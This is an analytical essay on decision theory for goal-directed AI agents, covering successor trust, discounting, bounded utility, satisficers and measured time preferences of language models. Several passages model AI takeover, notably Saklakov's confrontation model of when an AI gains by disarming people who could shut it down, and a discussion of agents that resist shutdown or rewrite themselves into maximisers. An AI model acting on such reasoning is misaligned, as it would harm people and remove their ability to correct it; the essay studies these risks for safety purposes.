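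An agent wants someone to press a button at some time and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to its successor, which might be a rewritten version of its program or the same agent a day later. The successor has the same goal and reasons in the same way. The agent reasons that its successor will do only what it can prove will lead to someone pressing the button, and that whatever the successor can prove is true. It concludes that someone will press the button even if it leaves the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

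The faulty step is the agent's trust in every proof that a successor using the same logical system might produce. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out such trust. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if a system at least as strong as the standard axioms of arithmetic can derive "if X is provable, then X", it can derive X. A system that could derive that conditional for every X could therefore derive anything, including that 0 equals 1.

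The theorem also creates the opposite problem. A consistent agent that cannot trust its own system in general cannot trust a successor that uses the same system, so it may be unable to justify even a plainly safe handover. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that remain consistent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) has agents reason about what they may assert, which is a weaker notion than truth. If an agent proves that a statement is provable, it may assert that statement.

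A logic that lets an agent trust its successors must also keep it from trusting them too much. One partial remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker system than its predecessor's, so that the predecessor can prove it sound. Trust then runs out after a fixed number of handovers, which in effect creates a last period in which the agent can no longer rely on a successor and has to press the button itself.

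A simpler remedy works for a lone agent with a button. It gains nothing by waiting, so a rule to act whenever acting is no worse than waiting would make it press the button on the first day. The same rule would not stop the agent whose resources double, because each further wait is better than stopping. Only that agent needs an outside limit, or a discount rate high enough to cancel the growth.

### Whether there is a last period

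An agent cannot keep doubling its holdings of matter forever. The Earth contains about 10⁻²⁷ of the matter in the affectable universe, so an agent that began with one Earth would hold everything within reach after about 90 doublings. The doublings would slow down, because the volume of a region that expands at a steady speed grows with the cube of its age. After a billion years, the next doubling would take another 260 million years. Meanwhile, galaxies would keep moving out of reach, and eventually there would be no new ones to take.

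An agent can stop investing in any one place much sooner than it stops overall. Once the paperclip agent had used the few hours of sunlight needed to launch its probes, the metal left in that solar system would be of little further use for expansion, so the agent could start turning it into paperclips while the probes were still travelling. This would not make anyone living nearby safer, because the agent would begin consuming local resources when it stopped investing them.

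Once the agent could expand no further, it would stop gathering resources, but it would not necessarily use the ones it had. If a tonne of matter could do more next year than this year, an agent with linear utility would keep waiting even after it had taken every galaxy it could reach. An agent that wanted to do as much computing as possible might wait like this because the universe is cooling.

### Waiting for a colder universe

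In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might gather resources early and then leave them almost entirely unused until computing took less energy. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals during hot summers. They offered it as a solution to the Fermi paradox, suggesting that we see no aliens because they are dormant.

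The argument begins with Landauer's limit, which gives the minimum energy that a computer must dissipate when it irreversibly changes one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings where the computer releases its heat. Halving the temperature halves the energy required. A computer can avoid most of this energy use through reversible operations, whose inputs can be recovered from their results, but it must still use energy whenever it clears memory or corrects an error. Over a long enough time errors are unavoidable, so any civilisation with finite energy will eventually run out.

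The coldest natural surroundings on a large scale will be the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. Its temperature is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and the expansion of space lowers it exponentially. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, the temperature of the radiation that an accelerating universe itself produces. A joule of energy could then power about 10³⁰ times as many irreversible operations as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could if converted now.

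In their estimates, a civilisation that settles everything within range at 99 per cent of light speed gets about 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster. The gain from waiting is so much larger that a civilisation with one supercluster that waited long enough would do more computing than one that settled every reachable galaxy and used it all early. A civilisation could also do both, by expanding first and then waiting.

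The temperature floor also gives the agent a point at which to stop waiting. Without it, waiting longer would always bring a further gain, which Sandberg and colleagues call the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. In practice it might be sensible to stop much earlier. They estimate that after about 270 billion years, when the background has cooled to a hundred-millionth of a degree, errors will come mainly from quantum effects that further cooling does not reduce. By then, the energy needed per operation would have fallen by a factor of about 300 million. This is far less than 10³⁰ but still more than the gain from settling the rest of the affectable universe.

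A sleeping civilisation would also need to compute slowly after waking, because computing fast would heat it above its surroundings and so increase the energy each operation uses. Until it is nearly as cold as the background, the number of operations it can get from a fixed store of energy rises only with the fourth root of the time it takes, so taking 10,000 times as long yields ten times as many operations. It would have to keep control of its resources throughout. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that automatic guards could stop rivals, newly evolved civilisations and its own impatient members from using them.

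### The reply from thermodynamics

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait at present. Their objection concerns the entropy, or disorder, that a computer must move out of its memory to clear a random bit. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that this entropy must go into the background radiation, in which case the radiation's temperature determines how much energy is needed to clear each bit.

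But today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and so can absorb more entropy. Suppose a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use the engine to clear memory, pumping the entropy into the colder body, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can clear depends only on how far the bodies were from their maximum entropy at the start. If no heat leaks out, the civilisation can clear the same number of bits now or in a trillion years, however cold the sky is.

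Bennett and colleagues do find a reason to wait, but it applies only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference of this kind. It can then still exploit the contrast between its uniformly warm matter and the cooling sky. If it uses each small temperature difference as soon as it appears, it gains almost nothing after the first round. If it waits until the sky is as cold as it will get, the number of bits it can clear is inversely proportional to the final temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. Even then, it could put off the wait by trapping some of the background radiation in insulated containers and using these as cold bodies, for as long as it could find matter to build them.

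The reply seems right about the present, since the original calculation treated all of a civilisation's stored energy as fuel and none of it as a place to put entropy. Bennett and colleagues are more cautious about the far future, warning that their model leaves out the growing volume of space and the thinning of the radiation, and that a more realistic model might remove the reason to wait then too. They also point out that their argument isn't specific to computing. It applies equally to an agent that wants to arrange matter in particular ways, such as into paperclips, and loses some energy to friction.

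The two accounts have different implications for stars like the Sun. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as light over its lifetime. A sleeping civilisation that could later convert matter fully into energy would therefore have little reason to put the stars out while it waited. Bennett and colleagues stress that a civilisation permanently loses potential when entropy escapes into a sky it doesn't control, and sunlight escaping into space is one such loss. An agent that accepted their argument would have no reason to delay using the Sun and some reason to enclose it early, even if it had no immediate use for the light.

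## How impatience changes the answer

So far the agent has counted a paperclip made in a billion years as fully as one made today. An agent with a discount rate counts it for less. In the standard form, exponential discounting, the weight on later utility falls by the same proportion every year. At a rate d, utility that arrives in T years counts for 1/(1 + d)^T as much as utility now. If the agent could use its local resources L at once but would have to wait T years for the prize F, the break-even rule becomes

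Δ > (L/F) × (1 + d)^T

Suppose the agent can give up one planet to raise its chance of getting a thousand others by one percentage point. Without discounting, it would accept any increase above a tenth of a point. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, it accepts the one-point increase only if the other planets are less than about 230 years away. If they are more than about 700 years away, it would refuse even if the sacrifice raised its chance from zero to 100 per cent.

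The size of the prize matters much less than the wait. At this discount rate, a prize ten times larger justifies only another 230 years of waiting. A galaxy has a mass of about 10⁴² kilograms, and gaining one 9,700 years from now is worth the same as one kilogram today. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so the agent would value it at far less than a single atom it already has. Even the affectable universe would be worth less than the Earth is today if the agent gained it more than about 6,200 years from now.

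Other galaxies matter to the decision only if the discount rate is extremely low. Gaining a galaxy as far away as Andromeda for certain outweighs the Earth only at rates below about 0.0016 per cent a year. Most of the affectable universe is much further away. If all of it arrived in five billion years, it would outweigh the Earth only at rates below about one part in 80 million a year.

### Discounting against growth

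*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reduces many problems of this kind to a comparison of two rates. An agent should wait while its reward grows faster than its discount rate, and collect when the two rates become equal. If both rates are constant, the agent either collects at once or waits for ever. An agent whose resources double every period will therefore consume something only if its discount rate is above 100 per cent per period.

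If a reward's proportional growth rate falls over time, an impatient agent has a best time to stop waiting. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that rises by the same amount each year. By year t it is growing at a rate of 1/t, so an agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent should collect in year 20. The volume of a region that expands at a steady speed grows at a rate of 3/t. If an agent with discount rate d had to stop expanding before it could consume anything, it would stop after 3/d years, or 300 years at 1 per cent. If it could instead consume each star's matter on arrival, then at the same 1 per cent rate it would get more than 99 per cent of its discounted utility in the first thousand years. Either way, it would gain little from anything beyond the nearby stars.

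| Discount rate per year | Wait that reduces a galaxy's mass to the value of 1 kg | Best time to stop expanding | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,700 years | 300 years | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 97,000 years | 3,000 years | 1 part in 12,000 |
| 0.0012% | 8 million years | 250,000 years | 1 part in a million |
| One part in a billion | 97 billion years | 3 billion years | 1 part in 12 billion |

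An agent that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year would still invest heavily within the solar system. Dismantling Mercury takes about 31 years in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, and a delay of that length reduces the value of what follows by only 27 per cent. In return, the agent gets a large share of the Sun's output instead of the light that falls on a square kilometre of panels. Such an agent might take the Earth apart to grow within the solar system, even if it never sent a probe to another galaxy.

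Discounting also gives the agent with logarithmic utility and no last period a reason to begin consuming. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it consumes about 1 per cent of its resources every year, whatever return it earns on the rest.

### Impatience and danger

An agent may discount the future because it cares less about later utility, which economists call pure time preference, or because something, such as its own destruction, might stop it from getting the reward. Tannira and Bettencourt regard the second reason as the most important origin of discounting. A paperclip maximiser would treat a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction much like a 1 per cent discount rate, provided that its plans would fail without it. If a successor with the same goal would carry on, the maximiser has little reason to discount for its own destruction, and the main risk is that something with a different goal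 will replace it.

Time preference and the risk of destruction lead to the same choice between a planet now and a thousand planets later, but to very different responses to threats. Suppose two agents each expect one unit of utility a year for as long as they last, and each discounts at 1 per cent in total. The first has a time preference of 0.1 per cent and a 0.9 per cent yearly risk of destruction, so removing the risk would make its future worth ten times as much. The second has a time preference of 0.9 per cent and a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, so removing the risk would add only about 11 per cent. An agent that discounts because it is in danger therefore has a strong motive to end the danger, perhaps by disarming whoever could switch it off.

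Uncertainty about the danger also keeps the distant future relevant. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it faces a 1 per cent yearly risk, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it faces none. Its chance of surviving to any future date is then at least 1 per cent. If it has no pure time preference, the break-even probability for giving up the Earth rises only from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁵. With a pure time preference of 1 per cent, the weight it gives the future would keep falling towards zero, and it would never give up the Earth for the galaxies.

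### Plans that reverse

The uncertain agent's effective discount rate falls the further ahead it looks, because the futures in which it survives for long are mostly the safe ones. It can still stick to its plans, because if it survives for a thousand years, it will have good evidence that it was safe all along and will carry on as it expected to.

An agent whose basic preferences have a falling rate is less dependable. The usual model is hyperbolic discounting, which *LLM economicus?* (2024) writes as

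value = x/(1 + kd)

where x is the reward, d is now the delay, and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. Suppose k is 0.2 a year and the agent can have 100 tonnes of metal in 10 years or 150 tonnes in 15. It values the first at 100/3, or 33, and the second at 150/4, or 37.5, so it plans to wait for the larger amount. Ten years later, the 100 tonnes are available immediately and worth 100, while the 150 tonnes are five years away and worth 75. The agent takes the 100.

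Under exponential discounting this reversal can't happen, because the five years between the two rewards count the same from any date. A hyperbolic agent that foresees the reversal has a reason to bind itself, for example by rewriting its program while it still prefers to wait. Unless it does so, its present plan to leave a planet alone may not last.

Hyperbolic discounting also gives the far future much more weight than exponential discounting does. With k at 1 per cent a year, a reward five billion years away is worth one 50-millionth of the same reward now. This raises the break-even probability for the affectable universe from 10⁻²⁷ to only 5 × 10⁻²⁰. An exponential agent that started with the same rate would ignore the reward.

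### What impatience means for people nearby

A maximiser's impatience helps people's prospects in one way and harms them in another. It makes distant galaxies worth less to the maximiser, which weakens the motive to seize power to reach them. But it also makes any delay in using nearby resources a greater loss.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, so an AI with even a very slight wish to keep them alive might do so. One exception is an AI so impatient that it would lose much more than a millionth of the value it expects if it were delayed by a month. But he adds that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from power that takes time to win and is more likely to accept a deal.

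Losing one part in a million of value for each month of delay corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012 per cent a year. This is very patient by ordinary standards, since utility takes about 58,000 years to lose half its weight. An agent with this rate would still value a galaxy as far away as Andromeda at about 16,000 Earths. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the loss from a month's delay is more than 800 times Greenblatt's threshold.

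So the two effects do not cancel out. An AI that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year has little interest in other galaxies, but seizing power could still bring it the Sun's output, the planets and the nearest stars within a few decades or centuries. It keeps most of its practical motive for a takeover, while the share it would give up by sparing people rises from about one part in 60 billion to one in 1,200. Impatience is reassuring only when the discount rate is high enough for rewards to lose most of their value in the time a takeover needs. At 100 per cent a year, a reward five years away counts for 1/32 of its value, and an AI might well prefer whatever people would give it now.

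Impatience changes the trade between speed and safety in the same way. A patient agent with a 90 per cent chance of success would wait about 500 million years to make success certain. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it would wait about 11 years. If sparing the Earth meant a month's delay, the impatient agent would do so for safety's sake only if this cut its risk of failure by more than about one part in 1,200, compared with one part in 60 billion for a patient agent.

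### A model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by taking control from people who might shut it down. The AI receives a reward of one unit in every time step while it is running. Three other quantities determine its choice:

- γ, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to a reward one step later, so that γ = 1/(1 + d).
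- s is the chance in each step that people shut it down, if they are still in control.
- C is the one-off cost of confronting them, measured in steps' worth of reward.

If the AI leaves people in control, each step's reward counts for γ(1 − s) times as much as the one before, because the AI discounts it and may not survive to receive it. If the AI confronts them, it pays C and goes without reward for one step, but after that it runs for ever. The two options are worth:

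Leave people in control: 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

Confront them: γ/(1 − γ) − C

The AI confronts people if the second figure is larger. When C is zero, this happens if

γ > (1 − √s)/(1 − s)

which is the same as saying that the discount rate per step is less than the square root of the chance of shutdown. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each step, the AI confronts people if γ is above about 0.91, or in other words if its discount rate is below 10 per cent. With γ at 0.99 and the same risk, it would pay up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward to be rid of them. Saklakov gives these examples:

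| Discount factor γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Cost C | Gain from confronting | Does the AI confront? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | +47.8 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | −1.3 | No |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | +0.74 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | −1.26 | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | −1.33 | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | −0.33 | No |

Saklakov describes the AI in the last row as roughly indifferent, but the negative figure means that it would lose by confronting people.

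The threshold for γ is less informative than it looks. When C is zero, only the single step of reward it misses during the confrontation holds the AI back. If steps are days instead of years, that loss is trivial, and even a very impatient AI confronts people. The most reward the AI would give up to remove the risk of shutdown is a better guide. With very short steps, this is s/(d(d + s)) years' worth, where s is the yearly risk of shutdown and d is the yearly discount rate. Facing a 1 per cent risk, an AI with a discount rate of 1 per cent would give up 50 years' worth of reward, and one with a rate of 10 per cent would give up about 11 months' worth. Pure impatience therefore greatly weakens the motive that the risk of shutdown creates.

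The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead meant shutdown, an AI with γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if confrontation had no cost. In the model, the risk of shutdown and the cost of confrontation never change, so the AI cannot gain by waiting until it is stronger. The model also includes only one AI and treats people as a single authority.

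Saklakov then argues that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, peace cannot be stable, because people would foresee the confrontation and shut the AI down first. This argument assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but people may be unable to work out those of a complicated machine.

The most important omission here is any increase in the AI's reward after a takeover. The AI gains no galaxies, land or factories, so it would have no reason to confront people if they could never shut it down. Saklakov notes that a very short-sighted AI would confront people only if doing so brought some immediate benefit. The Earth's resources could be such a benefit, which would make C negative. An AI with γ at 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk of shutdown would confront people for an immediate gain worth just over a third of a step's reward.

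### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to measure time preference in language models, mostly by asking them to choose between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models answered consistently, and newer ones tended to be more consistent. When the user was given one of 36 names, the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, and the name made no significant difference.

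A questionnaire suggested much steeper discounting than *EconEvals*. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked models 27 standard questions about choosing between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. They fitted a hyperbolic discount curve to the answers and found k between 0.0016 and 0.0025 a day for models without an assigned persona, compared with 0.013 for people. The models look more patient than people. But if the curve holds for a full year, even the lowest k makes $100 today worth as much as $158 in a year, compared with $104 to $112 at the rates in *EconEvals*.

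Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later sum in each question to find where a model changed its answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average k was 0.076, about 30 times the questionnaire figure. When they asked it to reason step by step, it had no switching point on 17 of the 27 questions. It once chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week. At a lower offer, it gave inflation as one of its reasons.

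In a larger test, the same researchers gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a date by which the money had to be useful. When that date was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost always chose it. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because it picked whichever option was listed first. With no date set, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum in 94 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 94 per cent of cases when it was listed second but only 17 per cent when it was listed first, so its average of 55 per cent is a poor measure of its patience.

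Other results conflict too. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the premium rose or the delay shortened. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest shift the test could register, and some models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the wrong direction. The strongest recent models seem to give fairly stable answers to a fixed question, but those answers depend on how researchers ask it.

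*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. The paper infers that larger models place considerable weight on the future. This may be right over five years, but it may not apply to decisions about galaxies, where the delay could be 2.5 million years. Extending either curve that far means stretching it by a factor of 500,000, and the two curves differ most at delays that no experiment has covered.

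Such answers also may not predict what a model would do when it acts for itself. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources, and found that the answers did not consistently predict the play. Those tests concerned fairness and the environment rather than time, but the same gap could easily exist for patience.

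A further problem is that choices about money can reflect investment returns as well as time preference. Someone with no time preference should still prefer $100 now to $103 in a year if they can invest the $100 at 5 per cent. A model that answers as though its discount rate were 5 per cent may simply have learned what savings accounts pay. The tests are also far too coarse to detect the discount rates that matter here. Over five years, a rate of 0.0012 per cent reduces the value of $100 by about half a cent compared with perfect patience, while the five-year offers in *EconEvals* went up in steps of a dollar.

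## Diminishing returns and bounded utility

A perfectly patient agent may still turn down the galaxies if it has little use for so much. To see how the shape of its utility function matters, suppose it can either have the local resources L for certain, or take a gamble that yields the prize F with probability p and otherwise nothing. If having nothing has a utility of zero, the agent should gamble whenever p is greater than

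u(L)/u(F)

### Four utility functions

With linear utility, the required probability is L/F, as before.

Logarithmic utility needs an adjustment, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing. Suppose the agent has a reserve w that it keeps whatever happens. Its utility is then u(R) = ln(1 + R/w), and the required probability is ln(1 + L/w)/ln(1 + F/w).

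Capped utility rises in proportion to resources up to a ceiling M and then stays constant. If M lies between L and F, the required probability is L/M, because resources above M add no utility. If M is smaller than L, the sure option already gives the agent maximum utility, so no gamble can be better. If M is larger than F, the agent never reaches the ceiling and chooses as an agent with linear utility would.

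Exponential utility, u(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k), gets ever closer to a ceiling of 1 without reaching it. The scale k determines how quickly. Resources of k bring the agent to 63 per cent of its ceiling, 3k to 95 per cent and 7k to 99.9 per cent. The required probability is

(1 − e^(−L/k))/(1 − e^(−F/k))

In the table, L is one Earth. The prize is either a thousand Earths or the affectable universe, at 10²⁷ Earths.

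| Utility function | Chance required for 1,000 Earths | Chance required for the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Logarithmic, with one Earth in reserve | 10% | 1.1% |
| Capped at 10 Earths | 10% | 10% |
| Capped at half an Earth | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential, k = 0.1 Earths | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Exponential, k = 10 Earths | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Exponential, k = 1 million Earths | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ |
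| Exponential, k = 10³⁰ Earths | 0.1% | 10⁻²⁷ |

We can infer very little about which gambles an agent would take from the fact that its utility is bounded. The agent in the last row has bounded utility and would still give up the Earth for one chance in 10²⁷. The logarithmic agent has unbounded utility, yet it wants odds of better than 1 in 100 for everything within reach. It would accept one chance in a million only if the prize were at least about 10^301,030 Earths. Unbounded utility makes a difference only if prizes of that size might exist, and then it leads to paradoxes of its own.

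The result depends on k. If k is much larger than F, the curve is almost straight over the whole range and the agent behaves as if its utility were linear. If k is much larger than L but much smaller than F, the required probability is about L/k. If k is much smaller than L, the agent will give up almost nothing for more. k could fall anywhere in the 27 orders of magnitude between one Earth and the affectable universe, and an agent with exponential utility demands at least a 1 per cent chance only if k is below about 100 Earths. An agent with a cap equal to all the stars of the Milky Way has a bounded goal by any definition, yet it would trade the Earth for one chance in 5 × 10¹⁶ of the larger gain.

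Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, illustrated the same point with an AI that values copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10 per cent chance of all of it. If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, it prefers the gamble. If n is much larger, it may stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to more resources. Salamon adds that this AI might be fairly cautious about ordinary resources, because its ability to run physics experiments would not grow in proportion to its territory.

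The agent in the main example usually has some chance of the galaxies already, and giving up the Earth only improves it. With linear utility, the starting chance made no difference. It does when F is far more than the agent needs, because the Earth is then useful only if the agent fails to get F. Suppose its chance of success is p₀ if it keeps L. It should give L up if

Δ > (1 − p₀) × u(L)/u(F)

If k is 10 Earths, the agent would therefore give up the Earth if doing so removed more than 9.5 per cent of its remaining risk of failure. This threshold is nearly five percentage points if the agent starts with an even chance of success, but less than a tenth of a point if it is already 99 per cent sure of success. If k is a tenth of an Earth, giving up the Earth would have to remove practically all of the remaining risk.

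### Constant absolute risk aversion

An agent's absolute risk aversion is the proportional rate at which its marginal utility falls as its resources increase. For exponential utility with scale k, this rate is 1/k at every level of resources, so economists call the attitude constant absolute risk aversion. They usually give the coefficient α = 1/k rather than k.

The agent's choices do not depend on what it already owns. If it owns w and gains R, it falls short of its ceiling by

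e^(−(w + R)/k) = e^(−w/k) × e^(−R/k)

The first factor is the same for every option, so changing w multiplies all the shortfalls by the same amount and does not change their order. This also holds if w is uncertain, as long as it does not depend on which option the agent picks. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends this shape as a target for training AIs, points out that no other kind of risk aversion has this property, though risk-neutral agents share it.

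*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) works through a case in which k is $100. The agent values an even chance of $100 at about $38, so it would choose the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. It would make the same choices if it had a million dollars. An agent with logarithmic utility would value the gamble at $41 if it had $100, and at within a cent of $50 if it had a million.

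This matters a great deal for an expanding agent. Suppose two agents have each acquired a million Earths and can stake one more on a chance of gaining the affectable universe. Success has made the logarithmic agent bolder. It required a 1.1 per cent chance when it had one Earth in reserve, but now accepts one chance in 48 million. The exponential agent with k at 10 Earths still requires 9.5 per cent, as it did at the start.

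Caution depends on the size of the stakes. Forethought describes an agent with k at $1 million that is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so anyone who saw it make only small bets would think it was risk-neutral. But an agent with exponential utility values an even chance of any sum, however large, at no more than about 0.69k. This agent would take a sure payment of about $700,000 over an even chance of owning the universe. If k were $100, it would take about $70.

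### Whether a satisfied agent leaves the rest alone

An agent that will not gamble for more resources may still take them if it can do so safely. The exponential agent always gains a little from having more. The capped agent gains nothing further once it reaches its ceiling, but it can never be quite certain that it has reached the ceiling or will stay there, so more resources may still be useful to it as insurance.

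Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It could then test them a second and third time. Each round of tests adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom makes a similar argument about an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to build defences around it.

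In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion". The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Infrastructure profusion* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, in a way that prevents humanity from realising its long-term potential.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom says that the paperclip agent could go on acquiring resources without limit if it gave up nothing relevant by doing so. He expects an advanced agent to give up very little, because a single self-copying probe could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Impatience would not necessarily stop the agent, since one that discounts what a probe will gather in 100 million years also discounts the resources needed to launch it then by almost the same factor. He accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile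 for agents without such technology, or for those that arrive after others have taken everything.

An agent that cares only about 32 paperclips has no reason to conserve metal, energy or time for their own sake. It has reason to hold back only if acquiring resources might endanger the paperclips, for instance by provoking people to attack. How much it takes then depends on how quickly the benefit of taking more falls. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, each check halves the remaining chance, and each check carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. The agent stops after 13 checks. If the risk per check were one in a trillion, it would stop after 33. Independent checks reduce doubt so quickly that carrying them out does not require a planet's worth of resources.

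The agent's demand for resources would have to come from doubts that repeated counting does not remove. If its sensors or memory might be faulty, counting a thousand more times with them would help little, and it might need to build quite different instruments. Defence could require even more resources. Suppose that the paperclips face a 1 per cent chance of destruction, and that surrounding them with G Earths' worth of guards divides this chance by 1 + G. The agent would stop at about 100 Earths if acquiring each one carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, and at about 100,000 if that risk were one in a trillion.

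These illustrative figures suggest that an agent with a very modest goal may still seek a lot of resources. A modest goal also does not make people any safer from an agent that fears them. If people have a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything an agent has, removing that chance raises its expected utility by about 1 per cent, whether its utility is linear or capped. For an agent near its utility ceiling, greater security is almost the only improvement left. But such an agent can avoid the risk of provoking a fight by doing nothing, so it would leave people alone if it judged moving against them more dangerous than tolerating them.

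### Satisficers

An agent might avoid endless checking if it were a satisficer, which settles for a good enough option. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that needs only to reach a set level of expected utility. If its utility equals the number of paperclips it has made and its target is nine, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. It then has no reason to make more or to count the ones it has.

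Armstrong argues that this contentment may not last if the agent can rewrite its own program. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser at work as with a satisficer. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could therefore turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan. If rewriting itself is easier than carrying out the plan, this may be the first satisfactory option it finds. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programming very reliably rules out such moves.

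The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it prefers to. If its existing plan already meets the target, rewriting itself is no better by its own standard, and the definition does not determine which it will choose. Several readers made this objection. One of them, BruceyB, also supplied a case in which rewriting is the only satisfactory option. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine and, if it turns those down, ten. The satisficer knows it would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so it expects nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser before the toss. It could also do so by committing in advance to turn down the nine, but that is the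 maximiser's plan.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "good enough". Armstrong's satisficer is content when the average number of paperclips reaches a threshold, whereas a capped maximiser applies the threshold to the number in each outcome and then averages. Another reader compared the two on a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The average is ten, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts the gamble, even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The capped maximiser gives the gamble practically no value and makes nine paperclips instead. But it goes on checking endlessly, which Armstrong's satisficer avoids only because it tolerates almost any risk of failure.

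Armstrong tried to combine the advantages by requiring the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold again. He found that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then receive no evidence that could lower its expected utility. Banning self-modification would not be enough, because the agent could build a separate maximiser to do the work, or a self-copying paperclip factory with no goals. The factory might keep running long after the agent had reached its threshold.

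### Goals with limits built in

If the cost of acquiring resources is uncertain, designers might try to limit the agent's goal directly. One reader of Armstrong's essay proposed agents that maximise until they meet some criterion and then stop. This would prevent endless checking after the criterion is met, provided that the agents also shut down whatever they have built, but it wouldn't limit what they do before then. Armstrong replied that such an agent would still need a rule for choosing between ways of meeting the criterion, and if that rule favoured the fastest way, the agent would be maximising speed. It might then build a great many factories to make ten paperclips.

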